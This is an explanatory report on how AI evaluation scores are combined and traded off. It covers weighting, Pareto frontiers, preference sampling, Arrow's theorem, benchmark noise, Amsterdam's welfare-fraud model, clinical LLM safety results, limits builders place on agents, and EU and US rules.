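The choice of weights can determine which model ranks first. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) applied several sets of weights to results from DecodingTrust, which scores language models from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including three kinds of robustness. The last row is a plain average of the same scores.

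| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent on each kind of robustness, 8 per cent on everything else | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| 30 per cent on avoiding toxic text, 10 per cent on everything else | 63.6 | 67.4 | 75.8 |
| Equal | 69.2 | 72.5 | 74.7 |

Weighted sums also have a blind spot. Suppose three models score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) for accuracy and stability. If accuracy has weight w and stability has weight 1 − w, their totals are

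10w, 4 and 10 − 10w

Suppose two extreme models score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two criteria, a balanced model scores (4, 4), and the criteria are weighted w and 1 − w. The balanced model's weighted score is always 4. The extreme models score 5 each at w = 0.5, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 5. No choice of w gives the balanced model the highest score, even though it is on the Pareto frontier, because (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the two extremes. A balanced model scoring (6, 6) would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Requiring a score of at least 3 on each criterion leaves only the balanced model, because both extremes fail.

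Whether the balanced model is the best choice depends on the use. A company that could send half its cases to each extreme model would average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both accuracy and stability. A hospital that needs every diagnosis to come from a tolerably accurate and tolerably stable model can't split its cases this way.

A floor rules out any option that falls short, however slightly, and gives no credit for exceeding the minimum. With a floor of 3 on stability, a buyer who maximises accuracy will choose (4, 4) over (3.9, 9), giving up 5 points of stability for a tenth of a point of accuracy. Still, people often find a floor easier to state and defend than a weight. Vidal and Ferry give both versions for training a short linear model, where the developer can cap the number of features or add a penalty for each one. An engineer can explain to a colleague why a form should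 have at most ten questions, but would struggle to explain why each question should add a penalty of 0.003 units of loss.

Presenting the frontier lets people see the available trade-offs before they choose weights. They may find, for instance, that a small loss of accuracy brings a large gain in stability. This works well with few criteria. In a simulation by Steinle, only 30 of 1,000 random models scored on three criteria were on the frontier. In real results on more criteria, the frontier included a much larger share of the candidates, with 7 of the 8 models in DecodingTrust and 11 of 21 in TrustLLM, a similar set of tests covering six aspects. A hospital could reasonably apply floors where it has a firm minimum, then look at the frontier of the remaining models.

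### What a single score hides

A composite score lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. An agent scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three dimensions has the same average as one scoring 0.7 on all three.

The Princeton reliability index averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out. They calculate safety as

1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations

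with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation, such as exposing private data, in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99. Had safety been a fourth equal part of the index, those violations would have lowered the total by 0.0025, which a trivial improvement in consistency could cancel. The researchers therefore treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Their safety score can hide things too, since an agent with low-severity violations in 4 per cent of tasks also gets 0.99. Anyone who cares about disasters has to look at the count of severe violations.

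Averaging can also make models seem to differ in fewer ways than they do. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 sets of agent results across dozens of benchmarks. A single underlying dimension accounted for 67.1 per cent of the variation when results were averaged by benchmark, but only 32.0 per cent across individual tasks. Some of the difference is probably noise, which averaging removes, but the paper concludes that a single overall ranking also loses real structure.

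A score may leave out attempts on which the model returned nothing. *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026), a September benchmark by Fronset, a company that recommends models for particular jobs, gave Qwen 3.7 Plus 9.67 out of 10 for extracting structured data and DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.54. But Qwen answered on only 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 80 per cent for DeepSeek.

### Sampling the weights

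People often can't say what weights they want. Steinle's answer is preference sampling, which tries a great many:

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Compute every model's weighted sum.
3. Record a win for the model with the highest total.

A model's score is the share of random draws of the criterion weights in which it ranks first. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares of a whole. The user sets one number per criterion. If every number is 1, all sets of weights are equally likely. Raising one number increases that criterion's average weight. Raising them all makes the draws more alike, which suits a user who is surer of her priorities.

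With the number for every criterion set to 1, GPT-4 ranked first in about 45 per cent of the draws of the weights on TrustLLM. Four other models won almost all the rest, and the remaining 16 won almost none. Doubling the number for privacy raised its average weight from 17 to 29 per cent, which put a Llama 2 model first.

The method assumes that a user's priorities can be written as weights in a sum, so it too can overlook balanced models. In the three-option example, each extreme model would win half the draws and the balanced one none. The results on TrustLLM were similar. Ernie had the second-highest average of the 21 models but a preference score of zero, while Open-Assistant, 17th by average, scored almost 10 per cent because it did well on fairness. This ranking would be a poor guide for a buyer who wants a good all-rounder.

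Steinle reports that only four of the seven frontier models in DecodingTrust ever won, even after 100 million draws, and finds this surprising because he expects every frontier model to win eventually. But the published scores show that one of the seven, Vicuna-7b, can never win. A blend of three quarters of Llama-2's score and one quarter of GPT-3.5's beats Vicuna on all eight aspects (on resistance to deliberate attacks, by 52.4 to 52.2). The blend therefore has a higher total than Vicuna whatever the weights, which means that at least one of the two models in it must also have a higher total.

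Preference sampling also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, and each model's score depends on which other models are included in the comparison. Steinle suspects that GPT-4 did worse on DecodingTrust than on TrustLLM partly because some wins that would have gone to GPT-4 went to GPT-3.5, a similar model.

### Limits from voting theory

Economists know this last problem from elections, where a candidate with no hope of winning can change who does. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three options and two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

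- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete overall ranking that never goes round in a circle.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always gets their way.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.

The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's impossibility theorem is also a problem for choosing between scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn had listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as marks of a good theory. If each mark gives a ranking of the rival theories, as a voter ranks candidates, then no acceptable general rule can combine the rankings.

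The same reasoning applies to models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat each metric as a voter. They give this example from a test of formal logic, where shorter times and shorter answers count as better.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

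GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote has no winner. The researchers found such a cycle for at least one set of three metrics in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two models should not depend on a third. In one subject, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama-2. Llama-2 was less accurate than every other model, so it left their accuracy ranks unchanged. But it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's speed rank, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

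There are two well-known ways around the theorem. One relies on the fact that real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. If models can be put in an order, such as smallest to largest, so that each metric's scores peak at one point and fall steadily on either side, majority voting among the metrics gives a consistent ranking. This pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that the researchers tried. A benchmark's designers can check for it before they publish a ranking.

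The other way to avoid Arrow's result is to use more information than rankings. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) contrasts Arrow's setting with that of Amartya Sen, who allowed voters to report how much they value each option. Sen also showed that these amounts aren't enough unless they can be compared between voters. A weighted sum of raw scores satisfies the last condition, since adding a model doesn't change the others' totals, but someone must first decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as losing a point of accuracy. Setting a floor instead requires a judgement about what level is acceptable. So a reasonable choice is still possible under Arrow's theorem, but it requires some judgement about how the criteria compare, which the rankings alone don't provide.

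In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmark*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this trade-off in benchmarks that combine many tasks. They define diversity as how much model rankings differ between tasks, and sensitivity as how much irrelevant changes affect the overall result. Examples of such changes in the accompanying software, Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), include adding weak models and altering a metric in a way that shouldn't matter. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. They describe the overall rankings of existing benchmarks as highly unstable.

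When a benchmark averages task scores, the scale of each task can determine which model ranks first. If model X scores 80 on one task and 40 on another, and model Y scores 70 and 55, Y leads with an average of 62.5 to X's 60. Marking the second task out of 50 instead of 100 would change its scores to 20 and 27.5, and X would lead by 50 to 48.75. If X had been better at both tasks, no change of scale could have put Y ahead. A benchmark whose tasks all rank models the same way therefore gives stable rankings, but its tasks measure much the same thing. Composite trust scores are especially sensitive to scaling because their designers deliberately combine different properties.

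### Getting scores worth combining

All of this takes the scores as given, but testing one system properly is a lot of work. Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task, had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed details such as parameter names and date formats. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules, so the safety scores also include that model's errors.

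The error bars in that study extend one standard error each way, so roughly a third of such bars would miss the true value. The bars are wider when there are fewer tasks. If an agent succeeds on 70 per cent of single attempts, the standard error of one run is about 9 percentage points on 26 tasks and about 3.6 on 165 tasks. Repeating the runs reduces random variation within each task, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the test. A 4-point difference between two agents on 26 tasks is too small to rank them reliably.

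Fronset ranks a model on a task only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average quality extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average, on a ten-point scale. Of 11,284 results, 8,401 (74 per cent) were too uncertain to rank. Meeting this requirement takes about 216 ratings if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Halving the margin to 0.1 points would take four times as many.

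Running an agent more times does not correct errors in the answer key. When Rabanser's team compared the full set of airline tasks in τ-bench with the 26 that earlier researchers had verified, all the agents were much more accurate on the verified tasks. Predictability improved most noticeably, because an agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. In the worst case, where good work is marked as a failure on all 24 faulty tasks, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and reports that level of confidence, would appear to succeed 47 per cent of the time.

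Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the verified tasks, possibly because of how the team calculates them. Repeated failure counts as consistent, so a faulty answer key can raise an agent's consistency score. Robustness is a ratio of two accuracy figures, so an error that lowers both in proportion cancels out. A faulty key can therefore distort the comparison between criteria as well as the score on each.

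### Checks that withhold answers without repairing them

Many companies try to get around a trade-off by adding checks to a model they already have. *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a 2026 trade-press article from InfoQ, reports a benchmark of six such checks for record extraction by a language model. Voting between answers and asking the model to correct itself withheld doubtful records but did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules, did better than paid models. The quality of the first extraction limited how many good records the system could deliver.

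The article recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy. In an invented example, a model extracts 1,000 records and gets 850 right. A checking layer then withholds 150 records, of which 100 are wrong and 50 are right. Of the remaining 850, 800 are right, so accuracy rises from 85 to 94 per cent, but the yield of correct records falls from 850 to 800. The layer has moved the system along its risk-coverage curve, much as abstaining does. This may be well worthwhile, but someone still has to deal with the 150 withheld records. InfoQ also recommends replacing generation with a fixed lookup where possible, for example by taking a postcode from an official list instead of having a model write it.

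Voting can correct errors when they are independent. If five models are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one model. The trade article's result is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is what you would expect if most of the errors were shared.

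Other small experiments suggest that repairing an answer takes information the first attempt lacked. In Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), a report on a small project's own blog, five small models answered each question and cited passages they had looked up. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then judged whether each passage supported the answer, without seeing the correct one. A fixed rule started from the most popular answer and could switch to another based on these checks. The procedure fixed 91 answers and introduced 12 new mistakes, but it failed a safety test. The checks also didn't test whether a passage was true, so one that wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia would count as support for the answer "Sydney".

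Yu (2026), in *Trust as a Trajectory Property*, found that having a model criticise its own answers cut accuracy from 88 per cent with no checking to 56 per cent, whereas checking by a different model raised it to 90 per cent. The 2-point gain could be chance, but the 32-point loss is too large to be. A developer who added self-criticism as a precaution without measuring its effect would have made the system much less accurate.

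## What have operators and regulators of deployed systems done?

Operators have usually handled conflicts between accuracy and other properties by limiting what a system may do, having a person check its work, or switching it off. They often don't measure how much accuracy or capability they lose by doing this. Researchers who measured the loss in four public programmes found that fairer selection changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point. Regulators in Europe and the United States mostly require a process or a disclosure, and let developers decide which property to prioritise.

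### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can request bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an MIT Technology Review article, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

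The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, so staff could see how each feature affected an applicant's score. The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also gave several versions of the model to journalists, who could build a hypothetical applicant and see how the model scored it. Nobody reported how an opaque model would have done on the same data, so the case doesn't show whether using an explainable model reduced accuracy.

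Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants (per cent) | Non-Dutch applicants (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9 | 43.9 |
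| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice still allowed unequal treatment. The table implies that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate (13.7/25.9 and 17.7/43.9). If the city had brought both groups to 14 per cent on its chosen measure, the model would have flagged about 26 per cent of the blameless Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of the blameless non-Dutch ones. When groups differ in the share of applications that deserve investigation, an imperfect model can't equalise every measure at once, but a poor model may have room to improve on several. Lighthouse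 Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted its training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. It gave more weight to Western nationals' applications that had deserved investigation and to other applicants' that had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and a high score. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, so at that stage the city seemed to have gained both accuracy and fairness.

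Both gains disappeared in a 2023 live pilot covering nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Part of the problem was that more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess investigations but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may explain some of the bias. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of 800 women and 12.3 per cent of 800 men (invented figures with the same ratio), the gap would be 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7.

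The two accounts differ on how the pilot worked. The MIT Technology Review article says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the second account is right, the city lost its best way to judge the model, which was to compare it with people assessing the same applications.

In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, although its manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The city then went back to caseworkers, which avoided the risk of a biased model but left bias in the process, because its own tests had shown that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

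A council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected from the start, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Better accuracy or fairness figures would not have resolved this objection, because it was about whether to score people at all.

A readable formula was also not enough for outsiders to check the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only totals. It could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Outsiders had to trust figures from the organisation they were checking, as METR did in its reviews of Anthropic.

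### Four public programmes in which fairness cost little

Unlike Amsterdam, which was choosing people for an unpleasant investigation, many public programmes choose people to help and have too few places for everyone who needs it. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such cases in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*.

| Programme | Number selected | Share of all cases with the problem (per cent) | Groups compared |
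|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | 12 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 | 43 | Neighbourhood income |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25 | Age relative to school year |
| Help for classroom fundraising appeals, United States | 1,000 | 24 | School poverty |

The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem. They measured fairness by comparing groups' recall, the share of cases with the problem that the programme reached. The uncorrected models were about twice as precise as random selection in three programmes and more than four times as precise in Kansas, but they were unfair. In Kansas, recall was 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250 per cent.

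The correction kept the same model but set a separate cut-off score for each group, so that recall was equal across groups and the total number selected stayed the same. This may have little effect on precision. In an invented example, a programme moves 60 of its 500 places from group A to group B. If 50 per cent of the people who lose places need help, and 45 per cent of those who gain them do, the programme reaches 30 fewer people in need in A and 27 more in B. Precision falls by 3/500, or 0.6 percentage points, while recall may change a great deal in a small group.

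Rodolfa and colleagues chose the cut-offs on data from one period and tested them on the next, repeating this over five to ten periods in each programme. The correction did not change precision by more than one percentage point in any programme. In Kansas it nearly equalised recall for Black and white people. The results for Hispanic people, about 11 per cent of the population there, varied more.

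This correction carried over to later periods better than Amsterdam's. One likely reason is that these models were trained on the same kind of population they were tested on, whereas Amsterdam's were trained on people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate.

The evidence is a limited guide to live systems because the fairness results come from historical data and the fundraising programme was hypothetical. The researchers suspect that the loss would be larger in a programme with more places, or where the data predict need much less accurately for one group. Their method also applies different cut-offs to people of different races, and they leave the legal implications to later work. Still, the results show that an operator can sometimes meet a fairness requirement with almost no loss, though the operator has to measure the loss to know whether that is the case.

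### Higher accuracy without safer answers in medicine

A total error rate counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures the dangerous ones separately. The researchers gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, after a radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly harm a patient if someone acted on them. They count choosing one of these answers as a high-risk error, and call it dangerous overconfidence if the model also gives that answer consistently when asked repeatedly.

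They then varied the information that the models received. The table gives averages over all 34 models.

| Information supplied | Accuracy (per cent) | High-risk errors (per cent) | Dangerous overconfidence (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| As many retrieved passages as fit | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| One search of a radiology reference site | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| A report from a multi-step search agent | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
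| Expert notes plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Expert notes supporting the right answer | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

A hospital that looked only at accuracy would replace the single search with the search agent. Over 1,000 questions, the agent would make 28 fewer of the less serious errors but 7 more high-risk ones, a net gain of 21 right answers. It is therefore the worse choice for anyone who considers a high-risk error more than four times as bad as a less serious one.

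The difference in high-risk errors is only between one and two questions in 200, and a few questions have a large influence. On fifteen of them, more than half of the models made a high-risk error when they had no extra information. Another set of questions might reverse the ranking. The expert notes greatly improved both accuracy and safety, but their writers knew the right answers, so no hospital could supply such notes in practice. The study is good evidence that a small gain in accuracy may not make a system safer, but not that accuracy and safety generally conflict.

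Consistency was a poor way to detect high-risk errors. Without extra information, the models' average consistency score was 94.9 per cent on right answers and 87.8 per cent on high-risk errors, so repeating a question would expose few of the dangerous answers. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers changed the rate of high-risk errors by at most half a percentage point. In votes among three different models, all three gave the same wrong answer on about 6 per cent of questions, both without extra information and with a single search.

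These are examination questions, and a model may help people less than its score suggests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of scenarios. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used any source they liked. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes this as the largest user study of its kind. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and newer models may be better at getting missing details from patients.

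Medical knowledge also doesn't guarantee stable predictions. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a test of 16 models that includes pairs of cases differing only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. Models often changed their predictions of death risk or healthcare costs when only the patient's race changed. The average score for racial equity was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. Adding instructions to behave safely helped little.

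Asking doctors which model they prefer would not reliably avoid these problems. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* collected 18,685 comparisons of 13 clinical models from 736 clinicians and found that popular models could still fail often on harmfulness and accuracy.

The software around a model also affects its answers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two hospitals using the same model. One sends a question about drug interactions straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. The answers differ, so testing the model alone cannot distinguish the two systems. In an experiment with three leading models, the same instruction to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. An operator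 therefore has to test the whole system, including any safeguard copied from another system.

### The limits that builders place on agents

Builders of language agents seem to rely more on designing the system around the model than on changing the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines interviews with 20 teams and a survey with 306 responses, 86 of them about deployed systems. It reports that reliability was the main difficulty in development and that builders responded by restricting what agents do.

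| Practice | Share | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68 per cent | 60 survey answers |
| Fewer than five steps | 47 per cent | 60 survey answers |
| People check outputs | 74 per cent | 31 survey answers |
| Another language model checks outputs | 52 per cent | 31 survey answers |
| A fixed workflow instead of open-ended planning | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
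| No benchmark with expected answers | 15 of 20 | Interviews |

Step limits make sense because small error rates add up over a long task. A person who intervenes after ten steps can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

One AI agent for insurance must look up the customer's coverage, then review medical necessity, then identify risks, but it has some freedom within each step. Another agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but isn't allowed to alter the running system. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic checks.

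Builders also prefer simple methods. About 70 per cent use existing models with written instructions and do not adjust the weights. One reason is that a supplier's update can break a team's tuned model. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers, who typically checked the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest.

These choices give up some capability to gain reliability, but few teams could say how much. Only 39 per cent of teams compared their agent with the software or staff it was meant to replace or assist. Verification is easiest for coding agents, which can run tests. An insurer may not learn that its agent was wrong until the company loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed.

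The standard error is about 6 points on the 68 per cent figure, which is based on 60 answers, and about 8 points on the 74 per cent figure, which is based on 31. The figures for deployed systems leave out teams that abandoned their agents before release, and all the answers are builders' own accounts. The data come from April to November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so builders may now allow longer runs.

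### What the rules require

The main European and US rules mostly don't set how accurate, stable or open a system must be, so operators largely have to make these choices themselves.

| Provision | What it mainly sets | Force | What it requires when properties conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI risk framework | A process | Voluntary | An open and justified decision |
| US guidance on model risk in banks | A process | Not enforceable | No particular answer |
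| US law on planned changes to medical devices | A process, with limits that the maker proposes | Binding on makers that use it | An assessment of benefits and risks |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A process, disclosure and an "appropriate" level of performance | Binding once it applies | A balance, with a record of trade-offs |

NIST's framework addresses these trade-offs most directly. It states that an organisation may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, for example, and that measuring a trade-off does not show how to resolve it. It says organisations should make the choice transparently and be able to justify it in the setting where they use the system, but the framework is voluntary.

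US banks have had less prescriptive guidance since 17 April 2026, when three regulators replaced a framework from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes a risk-proportionate approach to matters such as validation, governance and models bought from outside suppliers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

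The guidance covers ordinary machine learning models but not generative or agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a language-model agent that reviews loan applications. The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. Other laws, including those against lending discrimination, still apply to both kinds of system.

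Since December 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that reads scans might plan to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92 per cent of tumours.

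Such a promise sets a minimum for average performance, which the FDA judges device by device instead of setting one number for all. That minimum doesn't prevent negative flips, so a maker would have to add a separate limit on the number of tumours that the old version found and the new one misses.

The EU AI Act has the most extensive requirements. Its high-risk category includes systems that score creditworthiness, screen job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits, so it would probably cover a successor to Smart Check. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life, but sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Other articles require automatic logs, human oversight, and enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its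 output.

The Act also addresses possible conflicts between these requirements. Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to find an appropriate balance. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to record any trade-offs made in meeting them. A provider that chose a slightly less accurate model because its answers were more stable would therefore have to document that choice. The Act does not give either property priority.

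The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to uses such as credit and hiring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The documentation is for regulators rather than the public, so a person refused a loan would not see the record of trade-offs. In many high-risk cases, however, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.
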